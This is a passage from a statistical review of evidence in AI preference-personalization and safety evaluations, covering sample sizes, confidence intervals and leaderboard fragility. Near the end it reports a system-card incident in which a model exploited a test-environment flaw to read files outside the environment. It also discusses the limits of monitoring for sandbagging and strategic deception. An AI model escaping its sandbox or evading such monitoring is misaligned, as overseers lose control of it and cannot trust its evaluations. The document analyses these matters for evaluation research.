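*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignX, a dataset of 1,311,622 preference examples, mostly from Reddit. Its users are composites, not individual people. To make an example, the authors take a post with several replies and have a language model rate each reply on 90 traits. They group similar replies, draw two from different groups and designate one as preferred. Then they search the rest of the data for replies that resemble the preferred one, and these become the user's history. The million users in the title are probably the 1,210,986 combinations of preferences that the paper counts.

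A language model also writes a description of each user, from a prompt that shows the two replies and asks who would prefer the first. The paper's own test set of 3,716 cases was built the same way. Given the description, the better variant of the method identifies the preferred reply 91.4% of the time. Given only the constructed history, it does so 58% to 60% of the time. Sampling error is at most 1.6 points either way, but the 91.4% mainly shows that a model can follow a description written by a model that had seen the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they infer their personas from behaviour, and that the dataset contains little real conversation between people and language models.

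*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on more than a million preferences that language models generated for synthetic users. The method shows the model a few of a user's past choices and teaches it to predict the next one. The paper tests this on up to 1,500 synthetic users and then on real people.

PersonalRewardBench, the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built to test SynthesizeMe, uses choices by real people throughout. It combines Chatbot Arena with PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries held five or six conversations with chatbots, often about values or controversial topics, and rated the answers. The authors turned the PRISM ratings into every possible pair of answers to the same message, leaving out near-ties. Their three filters then removed most of the data:

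| Step | Chatbot Arena, pairs (users) | PRISM, pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| User has at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Question leaves room for taste | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| AI judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The second filter used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better. Its decisions matched the authors' hand labels about 83% of the time. The third filter used five AI judges, which saw every pair in both orders. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, is also a judge in the main comparison, so the filter may distort Llama's score.

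Of the test users, 378 came from PRISM and the other 89 came from Chatbot Arena. The test cases came only from the last 30% of each test user's conversations.

### Do the win rates differ from 50%?

Li and colleagues train two variants of their method, both starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The in-context variant uses the user's history and description, which are included in its prompt. The preference-bridged variant uses a list of likes and dislikes that another model infers from the same history and description. GPT-4 compared both variants with the original Llama model on 400 random cases from each of four benchmarks. The paper concludes that both "consistently" outperform Llama on all four.

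The table gives win rates against Llama, with the 95% intervals that would apply if all 400 comparisons had a winner. UF-P-4 tests general qualities such as honesty, and P-SOUPS tests preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

| Benchmark | In-context variant | 95% interval | Preference-bridged variant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-4 | 76.6% | 72.4–80.7% | 52.4% | 47.5–57.3% |
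| PRISM | 64.7% | 60.0–69.4% | 68.9% | 64.4–73.4% |
| P-SOUPS | 68.4% | 63.8–72.9% | 56.4% | 51.6–61.3% |
| AlignX test set | 60.1% | 55.3–64.9% | 51.8% | 46.9–56.7% |

Two of the preference-bridged variant's four wins, at 52.4% and 51.8%, could easily be due to chance. If the variant were exactly as good as Llama, a split at least as uneven as 52.4% would occur in about a third of such tests, and one at least as uneven as 51.8% in nearly half. GPT-4 would have had to decide about 1,600 comparisons for a 52.4% split to be significant, and about 2,900 for a 51.8% split.

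The real intervals are wider, because GPT-4 could declare a tie and the win rates exclude ties. The paper doesn't report the number of ties, but it says the in-context variant won 60.14% of decided comparisons on the AlignX test set. The only totals up to 400 that can produce this figure are 138, 143, 148 and five numbers from 276 to 296. If the percentage is correct, at least 104 of the 400 comparisons were ties.

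The in-context variant's lead still holds. Even with 138 decided comparisons, its interval on the AlignX test set would run from 52% to 68%, and its other three wins need no more than 45 decided comparisons to be significant. The preference-bridged variant's win on PRISM is just as secure. That variant's win on P-SOUPS is significant only if GPT-4 decided at least 233 of the 400 comparisons, and we can't tell from the printed percentage whether it did.

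Another problem, which a larger sample would not resolve, is that the paper's two measures rank its variants in opposite orders on PRISM. GPT-4 preferred the preference-bridged variant's answers to the in-context variant's in 71.6% of decided comparisons, but on the paper's accuracy measure the in-context variant scored 76.7% and the preference-bridged one 52.4%. Both gaps are far too large to be chance. The accuracy measure tests which of two existing answers a model favours, while GPT-4 judged answers that the models wrote, and on this benchmark the two evidently don't measure the same skill.

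Four annotators also compared the models on the AlignX test set. The paper says that their judgments corroborate GPT-4's, but it gives only percentages:

| Comparison | Win | Lose | Tie | Smallest total that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context variant vs Llama | 45.91% | 37.70% | 16.39% | 61 |
| Preference-bridged variant vs Llama | 50.00% | 40.20% | 9.80% | 102 |
| Preference-bridged vs in-context variant | 39.53% | 48.84% | 11.63% | 43 |

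The last column is inferred from the rounded percentages. For example, 28 wins, 23 losses and 10 ties in 61 comparisons would match the first row to within a hundredth of a point. Multiples of the listed totals fit too. If the listed totals are right, the p-values for the two comparisons with Llama are about 0.6 for the in-context result and 0.35 for the preference-bridged result. At the same win and loss rates, the first would need about eight times as many comparisons to become significant, and the second about four times as many. The human study agrees in direction with GPT-4's verdicts, but it adds little evidence unless it was several times larger than these totals.

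The human study by Singh and colleagues is more convincing. They recruited 50 people, balanced by gender and continent. Each person first chose between pairs of answers, and the model used these choices as examples. The person then compared personalized answers with the untrained model's answers to 11 new questions. The paper reports that the personalized answers won 68.2% of the time, with an error of ±1.93 points. That is close to one standard error for 550 independent comparisons, so the 95% interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 64% to 72%.

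The 550 comparisons come from only 50 people. The least favourable assumption is that each person's 11 answers contain no more information than one, which makes the effective sample size 50 and gives a Wilson interval of 54% to 79%. This still excludes 50%, so the result holds however similar each person's answers are. An earlier version of the study had 25 people and a win rate of 71.2%. Under the same assumption, its interval is 52% to 85%, which barely excludes 50%.

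The reported p-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹ would fit about 250 independent comparisons, whereas 550 would give about 10⁻¹⁷. It would also roughly fit a Wilcoxon signed-rank test with one score per person, which ranks people by how far their share of wins is from half. With 50 people and this win rate, the test would typically give a p-value near 10⁻⁸. If the paper used this test, its analysis already allowed for repeated answers from the same person, but the conclusion is the same either way.

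Having only 11 questions is a bigger weakness than having only 50 people. The authors controlled which questions people could ask and prepared the answers in advance, so everyone probably saw the same 11. If differences between people account for 10% of the variance, the interval for new people and new questions would include 50% only when differences between questions accounted for about 30% or more. That would be a large share, but 11 questions are too few to rule it out with much confidence.

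The study also shows the limits of synthetic users as test subjects. In the corresponding test with 1,500 synthetic users, the method beat the untrained model 82.6% of the time, 14 percentage points more than with real people. GPT-4o judged the answers with each user's description in its prompt, and Singh and colleagues left out comparisons in which its verdict changed with the order of the answers. In the human study, they removed formatting differences and gave both sides the same number of viewpoints, which may explain part of the gap. Readers can see the gap because the method was also tested with people, whereas 15,000 synthetic users would only have measured the 82.6% more precisely.

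### Can the test sets resolve gains of a few points?

SynthesizeMe has a language model guess why a user made certain choices, and keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices. It writes a persona from these guesses and gives it to an AI judge along with some of the user's past choices. The abstract reports a gain of 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena, from 57.57% with a baseline that keeps a running list of facts about the user to 61.97% with SynthesizeMe, both with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

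Ryan and colleagues report intervals for these two scores that are about 1.4 times narrower than those for most of the trained reward models. Doubling the number of judgments narrows an interval by a factor of about 1.41, the square root of 2, so the difference is consistent with scores based on 568 judgments instead of 284.

The likely reason is that the authors showed each pair to the judges in both orders and counted it as two cases. This would explain why the intervals are narrow only for the AI judges and one trained method, GPO, which all read the two answers together and so could be sensitive to their order. The models with wide intervals score each answer separately, so a second order would change nothing.

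Whether the 4.4-point gain is significant depends on whether the test has 568 independent cases or 284. Wang's rule of thumb for paired differences gives an interval of about 0.4 to 8.4 points for 568 cases and −1.3 to 10.1 for 284. The second interval is closer to the truth if the judge usually gives the same verdict in both orders, and it could be wider still because the 284 pairs come from only 89 people. On 284 pairs, the gain would be significant only if the two methods disagreed on fewer than about 15% of them. The gain may well be real, but this test is too small to show it.

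The gain on PRISM is smaller but better supported. SynthesizeMe's best version beats the best baseline by 3.4 points with the same judge. The width of the printed intervals implies about 3,100 test pairs, which gives an interval of roughly 1.7 to 5.2 points for the gain. The pairs aren't independent, because they come from 378 people and several can come from one set of ratings. But the interval would include zero only if this dependence multiplied the variance by nearly 4 (the design effect). With about eight pairs per person, that would require a correlation of about 0.4 between paired differences from the same person, which is possible but high.

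The table also suggests that the gain comes from the past choices rather than the persona. With Llama 3.3 70B, the persona alone scored 53.7% on Chatbot Arena, below the plain judge's 56.7%. The past choices alone scored 61.97%, the same as the full method, and did slightly better than it on PRISM. The paper describes the past choices as crucial.

Results with other judges are less certain than they look. SynthesizeMe improved accuracy in 12 of 14 combinations of judge and dataset, which would be significant (p = 0.013) if the combinations were independent, but they all use the same two sets of test pairs. The intervals for the Qwen judges come from five runs. One judge improved from 60.7% to 63.9% on Chatbot Arena (p < 0.01). Repeated runs can show that the method helps on these 284 pairs, but the gain amounts to nine pairs and could easily disappear with a different set of users.

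Li and colleagues test accuracy on more cases, 868 to 3,716, but they choose their best results from different variants and amounts of training data. They report that their method beats the baselines by 9.83 points on PRISM and 32.25 on P-SOUPS. The first figure comes from the in-context variant trained on 7% of the data, and the second from the preference-bridged variant trained on all of it. The in-context variant trained on all the data would gain 1.3 points on PRISM and 13.9 on P-SOUPS. On PRISM, the preference-bridged variant scores 11 points below the best baseline with full training and 14 points below with partial training.

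The 9.83-point gap is significant on 868 independent pairs however often the two models disagree, so sampling error is not its main problem. Even in the least favourable case, it would remain significant with a design effect of almost 4. But the 1.3-point gap is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. The significance marks in the table are for comparisons between each baseline and the best of the four trained versions, so they don't support a claim about any version chosen in advance.

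The same paper makes a smaller claim about models given further training on preferences about humour and practicality. Its two variants score 53.6% and 53.7% on 1,000 test cases, compared with 51.8% for Llama with the same training, and the paper calls both gains significant. On 1,000 shared cases, a 1.9-point gain is significant only if the models disagree on fewer than about 9.5% of them, and the paper doesn't report how often they disagree. Llama's printed score of 51.82% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 1,000, so the scores may be averages over several runs or based on a different number of cases.

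PersonalRewardBench has since become a test for newer methods. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, train a reward model that writes out a persona and a set of scoring criteria before it scores an answer. They report an average gain of 2.31 points over the previous best method. Compared with the strongest baseline in each column of their table, the gains are:

| Test set | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model | Smallest detectable difference |
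|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2.9 points | 1.4 points | about 7.5 points |
| PRISM | 2.1 points | 2.5 points | about 2.4 points |

The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb, on the assumption that the test sets have the same 284 and roughly 3,100 pairs and that the pairs are independent. The two Chatbot Arena gains amount to about eight and four pairs. Detecting a true gain of 2.9 points with 80% power would take about 1,900 pairs, nearly seven times as many as the Chatbot Arena test set has.

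On PRISM, the gains exceed a half-width of 1.7 points, so they would be significant if the pairs were independent. A design effect of 1.5 would make the smaller gain non-significant. But Zhang and colleagues may have used more pairs. In a separate analysis, they divide PRISM samples into 50 groups averaging 154.8 samples, or 7,740 in total, and report the same 65.3% accuracy as in the main table. If those are all test pairs, the evidence for the gains is stronger.

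The printed errors don't settle whether the gains are real. The paper calls them standard errors over five runs, which would leave out the noise from the choice of pairs. They are also too large to be standard errors of that kind. On 284 fixed pairs, randomness in the answers should give the average of five runs a standard error of at most about 1.3 points, but all the printed errors for Chatbot Arena are larger, even for judges that involve no training. They may be standard deviations of single runs.

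P-GenRM can also generate several sets of criteria for a user, add scores based on similar users' preferences, and average the results. The best of nine such settings raises the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. The PRISM result is 4.8 points above the strongest baseline, with an interval of about 3.1 to 6.5. That interval would include zero only if the design effect were about 8 or more. Choosing the best of nine settings probably inflates the gain, but not by nearly enough to explain it.

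The test set is too small to show which setting is best. The paper highlights that 16 sets of criteria plus eight similar users outperform 32 sets of criteria without similar users, but on Chatbot Arena the difference is 0.33 points, or about one pair in 284.

The smallest analysed sample is in P-GenRM's test on LaMP-QA, a set of questions that need long, personalized answers. Six language models answered the questions, and stronger models ranked the answers. The authors then measured how well each reward model reproduced this ranking. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The paper says that P-GenRM surpassed the larger model.

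All 21 correlations in the table are values that a single ranking of six items can produce, such as 19/35 = 0.543 and 21/35 = 0.600. They therefore seem to come from ranking the six models once in each of three subject areas. The possible values are 2/35 apart, and P-GenRM's three correlations add up to exactly 2/35 more than Qwen's. With six items, a rank correlation has to reach 0.886 to differ significantly from zero, and the highest in the table is 0.714. The comparison can't show a difference between P-GenRM and Qwen, however many questions the six models answered.

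### How well do models without personalization do?

To show that personalization itself helps, a paper has to compare its method with a model that is given no information about the user but has had the same chance to learn what people generally like. A gain over other personalized methods doesn't show this.

In the SynthesizeMe paper, such a model does very well. An ordinary reward model, trained to predict preferences without any information about the user, beats all three earlier personalized reward models:

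| Method (8-billion-parameter model) | Uses the user's history? | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | no | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| GPO | yes | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | yes | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | yes | 56.7% | 54.2% |

The test sets are large enough to detect these gaps. If the pairs are independent, even the smallest gap on PRISM, 6.1 points, is more than three standard errors under the least favourable assumption about disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained all four methods themselves and found the same pattern, with the ordinary reward model scoring higher than all three personalized ones on both datasets.

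The personalized models may have done worse partly because they had less data. The ordinary reward model learned from the unfiltered data, while the personalized ones apparently had only the filtered data, which for Chatbot Arena means 23 training users. A practitioner with the larger dataset would still do better with the ordinary model.

Adding SynthesizeMe's personas to the ordinary reward model tests personalization more directly, because the versions with and without personas both learn from the full data. On PRISM, the personas changed accuracy by −0.1, −1.2 and +0.5 points for the three model sizes. Each change has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so none is distinguishable from zero, and a benefit of more than about 2 points looks unlikely at any size.

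Personalization may also have little room to improve results on PRISM. Li and colleagues inspected its pairs and found that most reflected widely shared values, such as a preference for friendlier or more empathetic answers. A model that has learned what most people like can get such pairs right without knowing who is asking. The paper's results fit this explanation. Mistral 7B, which was not specifically trained for personalization, scores 66.9% on PRISM but only 40% on P-SOUPS, where the preferences in half of the cases are the opposite of those in the other half.

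The most direct evidence that a model uses information about the user comes from changing that information and keeping the question the same. Li and colleagues reversed both the preferences in the user's history and the correct answer. On P-SOUPS, their two variants switched choices in about 60% of cases, compared with 5% to 15% for the untrained models. With about 1,800 cases, sampling error can't explain that difference. But the preferences were constructed, and in the other 40% or so of cases the variants kept the same choice even though the user now wanted the opposite.

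P-GenRM reports a similar check with real people. When the model scored answers using only the preferences of eight similar users, its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. The drop of nearly 8 points on PRISM is far larger than sampling error, so the user's own history clearly affects this model's accuracy. But on PRISM the full model is only 2 points ahead of an ordinary reward model without the history. The history may add little to what the ordinary model learns from everyone else, or P-GenRM may be worse at judging general quality and make up for it with information about the user.

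### The claims side by side

The intervals for accuracy gains use Wang's rule of thumb and treat pairs as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow. The pair counts for PRISM and the totals for the AlignX human study were inferred from the printed figures. In the table, P-GenRM is assumed to have the same test users as SynthesizeMe.

| Claim | Headline size | Analysed sample | People | Claimed gain | 95% interval | Verdict |
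|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX, in-context variant, AI judge, own test set | 1,311,622 examples | 138 to 296 decided comparisons | none | 60.1% wins | 52–68% at the smallest total | holds |
| AlignX, preference-bridged variant, AI judge, UF-P-4 | 1,311,622 examples | at most 400 | none | 52.4% wins | 47.5–57.3% or wider | not supported |
| AlignX, preference-bridged variant, AI judge, own test set | 1,311,622 examples | at most 400 | none | 51.8% wins | 46.9–56.7% or wider | not supported |
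| AlignX, in-context variant, human study | 1,311,622 examples | perhaps 61 | 4 annotators | 55% of decided comparisons | 41–69% | unresolved |
| FSPO, human study | over 1 million synthetic preferences | 550 comparisons | 50 | 68.2% wins | 54–79%, each person counted once | holds |
| SynthesizeMe, Chatbot Arena | 13,383 users | 284 pairs | 89 | 4.4 points | −1.3 to 10.1 | unresolved |
| SynthesizeMe, PRISM | 1,396 users | about 3,100 pairs | 378 | 3.4 points | 1.7 to 5.2 | probably holds |
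| P-GenRM (8B), Chatbot Arena | 13,383 users | 284 pairs | 89 | 2.9 points | −2.4 to 8.2 | unresolved |
| P-GenRM (8B), PRISM | 1,396 users | about 3,100 pairs or more | 378 | 2.1 points | 0.4 to 3.7 | borderline |
| P-GenRM (8B) with averaging, PRISM | 1,396 users | about 3,100 pairs or more | 378 | 4.8 points | 3.1 to 6.5 | holds |

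## How precise are safety tests and general alignment comparisons?

A typical safety test is large enough to show that training removed most of a model's harmful answers, but too small to show that one well-behaved model is safer than another. Detecting the difference between a 1% and a 0.5% rate of harmful answers with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model. Eight widely used test suites have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each.

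### BeaverTails and the DPO human study

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers. It has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 different question-answer pairs, which come from 16,851 prompts. Several people labelled each pair, and the abstract gives the number of labels as the number of pairs. Labels from different people agreed 81.68% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.63 between two labels of the same pair. The labels therefore estimate the share of unsafe answers about as precisely as 135,000 independent labels would, before allowing for pairs that share a prompt.

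The paper's safety comparison of four language models used 140 prompts, ten for each of 14 kinds of harm. A test of that size can reliably detect a gap of about 17 points, even if two models disagree on half of the prompts. The test gives much weaker support to the paper's statement that Vicuna-7B, a small open model, was about as safe as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the two models had equal scores and disagreed on 10% of the prompts, the confidence interval for the difference would extend 5 points in either direction.

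The results for single kinds of harm are even weaker. Ji and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged 10% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 20% of Vicuna's in the sexual content category, which is one answer out of ten and two out of ten. A model that gives ten safe answers out of ten could still fail up to 26% of the time.

The paper also compares training methods by having GPT-4 judge each one against the untrained Alpaca-7B model. The main method won 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness. All ten win rates in the table are multiples of 1/1,400, which would fit 700 prompts with ties counted as half a win. With 700 prompts, the 95% intervals would be about 83–88% and 80–85%, and the method would lead the next best by more than five standard errors on both measures. But Ji and colleagues also suggest why one baseline outscored another by 4.6 and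 5.4 points on the two measures. An unpaired test on 700 prompts gives p-values of about 0.06 and 0.04 for those gaps, so they may be mostly chance.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a related project, people labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. The drop is so large that a test with only twenty prompts per model would detect it more than 95% of the time.

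*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In a human study, volunteers preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts 58% of the time over summaries from a model trained with PPO, an established reinforcement-learning method. The paper's table lists 272 "respondents" for this comparison, but these are judgments. The whole study had 25 volunteers, who each judged 25 pairs. The 272 judgments cover 150 pairs, most judged twice, and apparently come from 11 people.

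If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from 52.1% to 63.9%. But two people who judged the same pair agreed 65% of the time, so they disagreed 35% of the time. With a win rate of 58%, the correlation ρ between their judgments follows from

0.35 = 2 × 0.58 × 0.42 × (1 − ρ), or ρ ≈ 0.28

The design effect is about 1.25, and the interval widens to 51.4–64.6%, which still excludes 50%.

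The small number of volunteers is a bigger problem. Each made 25 judgments, so a correlation of only about 0.03 between judgments by the same person would widen the interval enough to include 50%. Such a correlation could arise if, for example, some people care more about brevity than others. The volunteers were also mostly computer science students and recent graduates from one university. The study is reasonable evidence that DPO's summaries were no worse than PPO's, but weaker evidence that they were better.

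GPT-4's verdicts were also inconclusive. It preferred DPO 47% of the time with a simple prompt and 54% with a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. With 150 pairs, neither figure differs significantly from 50%.

### What can a low count of harmful answers establish?

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that on 4 of 328 test prompts, the model's answer scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses this result as its worked example. The observed rate is 1.2%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, or from about one prompt in 300 to one in 32.

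That interval treats the prompts as independent, but authors of safety tests often write many prompts from one template. The paper illustrates the effect with ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.9, and with 25 per template, which gives 3.4. Applied to the 328 prompts, these would have the following effect:

| Assumed design effect | Effective number of prompts | 95% interval for the rate (Wilson) |
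|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 328 | 0.5–3.1% |
| 1.9 | 173 | 0.3–4.2% |
| 3.4 | 96 | 0.2–5.9% |

The table uses Wilson intervals as an approximation because the exact interval is defined only for a whole number of independent trials. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate.

The 4-in-328 result also does not show how often a user would see a harmful answer. Anthropic drew five answers per prompt, 1,640 in total, but the count of four refers to prompts. If one harmful answer was enough for a prompt to count, the model gave between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total.

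When a test finds no harmful answers at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* asks a further question: how strongly does a clean result favour a low rate of harm over a higher one? Suppose the true rate is either p or half of p. A clean result on n independent prompts is more likely at the lower rate, by a factor of

( (1 − p/2) / (1 − p) )ⁿ

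AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The formula gives:

| Rates compared | Factor favouring the lower rate, 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 | 46,049 |

A clean result on AdvBench is good evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but almost worthless for harms that occur once in ten thousand. The paper presents this as a partial defence of safety benchmarks against critics who consider them close to useless. At rates around 1%, even a single harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7, because a model with the higher rate would usually produce about five.

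Shared templates also make a result of zero failures weaker evidence of safety. If the prompts are independent, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. If they come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, that chance rises to 2.6% under a beta-binomial model.

Comparing two models takes far more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. The paper estimates that a one-sided test to distinguish failure rates of 1% and 0.5% has 23% power with AdvBench and 59% with the largest of the eight suites. A two-sided test with 80% power needs 4,670 prompts per model if each model gets separate prompts. Developers can instead run both models on the same prompts, which reduces the requirement to about 1,560 if the safer model fails only where the other also fails. If the two never fail on the same prompt, the requirement stays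 near 4,700.

When an expert tries a hundred prompts, each based on the answers to the last, the attempts depend on one another and count as one trial. One trial can still be informative. Suppose a procedure finds a harmful answer in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, finding nothing is no evidence at all. Interpreting a clean result therefore requires the success rates against both kinds of model, and the paper notes that laboratories rarely publish even the rate for unsafe ones.

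All of these figures apply to prompts like those in the test. The paper compared AdvBench and a second suite of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On average, the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This doesn't show how well the suites represent the deliberate attacks they are meant to simulate, and the paper found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

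### Win-rate and reward-model benchmarks

General alignment benchmarks vary widely in size. The table gives the smallest difference in accuracy that each test set could detect with 80% power. These estimates use Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons and assume the cases are independent.

| Test set | Cases | Detectable difference, scores near 50% | Detectable difference, scores near 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
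| JudgeBench, pairs from one model | 350 | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, test split | 8,552 | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

The figures for RewardBench 2 are slightly too low because its overall score gives small categories extra weight. MT-bench, which has only 80 questions, is much less precise than any of these. If a judge compares two models once on each question and declares no ties, the better model needs a true win rate of at least about 65% for the test to reliably detect the difference.

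Researchers don't always test on all the cases they have. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) trained a DPO model on the 161,000 training pairs in Anthropic's data to check its code, then tested the model on 100 prompts and later on 500. For a score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends 9.8 points either way with 100 prompts and 4.4 with 500. With the whole test split, it would extend 1.1 points.

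New safety methods have to beat earlier safety methods, and those gaps are smaller than the one between a trained and an untrained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests a method called HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. The paper prints percentages. Those for the first test fit 83 prompts, and those for the other two fit 100 each, which gives these counts:

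| Test | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins minus losses, 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's own prompts | 29 | 37 | 17 | −1 to 30 points | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 | 11 to 45 points | below 0.01 |
| Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 | −1 to 33 points | 0.10 |

If the inferred counts are right, HC-RLHF has a statistically significant advantage in helpfulness but not in harmlessness. With the same win and loss rates, a harmlessness test would need about 240 prompts for 80% power. The first test is easily large enough to compare HC-RLHF with a model without safety training, against which it won 66 of the 83 comparisons and lost 5.

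### Can two votes change a leaderboard?

Leaderboards based on votes have far more data than these benchmarks, but their top positions can still be very close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes in historical Chatbot Arena data whose removal would change the leader. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the reward-model formula at the start. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates all the scores to confirm that the order has changed. This check rules out false reports of fragility, though the method can still miss a fragile ranking.

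Removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. MT-bench was much more stable. Claude-v1 replaced GPT-4 at the top only after 92 of 3,355 human votes were removed.

The result for Chatbot Arena mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Removing 1% at random should shift the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. For such a small shift to reverse the order 23% of the time, the gap must have been about 0.07 standard errors, while statistical significance requires 1.96. Removing 0.1% changed the leader in 3% of trials, which implies a gap of about 0.06. An ordinary confidence interval for the difference would have shown the tie.

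The percentage of votes removed can be misleading, because removing a small share of a large dataset can reverse even a statistically significant lead. Suppose two models are compared in n votes and one leads by L votes. The lead is significant if L exceeds 1.96√n, and removing slightly more than L of the leader's wins reverses the order. With 57,477 votes, a barely significant lead is 470 votes, or 0.8% of the total. With a million votes, it is 1,960, or 0.2%.

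Huang and colleagues reply that confidence intervals don't make their check redundant. They repeated it with ranks that treat models as tied when their intervals overlap, and removing 29 votes still added another model to the group in first place on Chatbot Arena. But any cut-off will have some models close to it, just as some p-values fall close to 0.05.

A better reason to remove votes and recalculate the scores is that this check doesn't assume votes are independent. Ordinary confidence intervals do, although the same people may vote many times. The check also identifies particular votes that researchers can inspect. But if researchers delete votes because they look odd, after seeing how those votes affect the scores, they can change a close ranking in either direction.

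The authors suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions, but the size of the top model's lead may be a simpler explanation. MT-bench compared only six models, and its top two came from different developers, whereas Chatbot Arena's top two were versions of one model. The authors also find that rankings are more fragile when scores are closer. Rankings can be fragile even without vague prompts or careless voters. In the professional basketball results they analysed, 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team.

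### Uncertainty in system cards

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Few of these results include enough detail to calculate an uncertainty interval. In a preliminary review of nine such disclosures, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of harmful cases and total cases. None of the nine reported the correlation between related cases.

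The error bars developers do publish often have the problems described earlier. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* gives the example of Google DeepMind, which reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system. Epoch AI, a research group, labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. Academic papers are no better on average, since only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test.

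Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model's net accuracy on factual questions was slightly below that of Mythos 5, "within error bars". This is a reason not to read much into the difference, but it doesn't show that the models are equally accurate. If both answered the same questions, a paired test might find a difference that isn't clear from separate error bars. The card also reports that the newer model gave more correct and more incorrect answers because it declined fewer questions. These changes partly cancel in a net score.

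A net score is also noisier than simple accuracy. Suppose it gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for no answer, and a model gets 40% right and 20% wrong. The variance is 0.6 − 0.2² = 0.56, compared with at most 0.25 for a right-or-wrong score. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval is ±4.6 points instead of about ±3.

The same card states that Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term strategic deception. Calculating an upper limit on the rate of such incidents requires the number of cases monitored and the share of real incidents that the monitoring would catch. If the monitor catches a share s and gives no alarms in n independent cases, the rule of three becomes 3/(n × s). With 10,000 cases and a monitor that catches half of all incidents, the upper limit is 0.06%. The card also describes one incident in which an outside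 tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. This proves that the model can do so, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it does.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. In everyday English, "significantly" means "considerably", so readers can't tell from the word alone whether the difference passed a statistical test.

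Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a much larger test of the same model. OpenAI simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models faced the same number of tasks and the flags were independent, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving once GPT-5.6 Sol had about 50 flags, or one in every 1,100 tasks. On a 520-prompt test, GPT-5.6 Sol would need to fail about once in every 11 prompts to produce that many.

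## What should a paper report to make a difference credible?

Eight pieces of information are enough for readers to judge most claims that one method beats another. They fit into a paragraph, a small table and a data file. None of the five standards compared below covers all eight, and only Miller explains what to do when several test cases come from the same user or source.

### What papers report now

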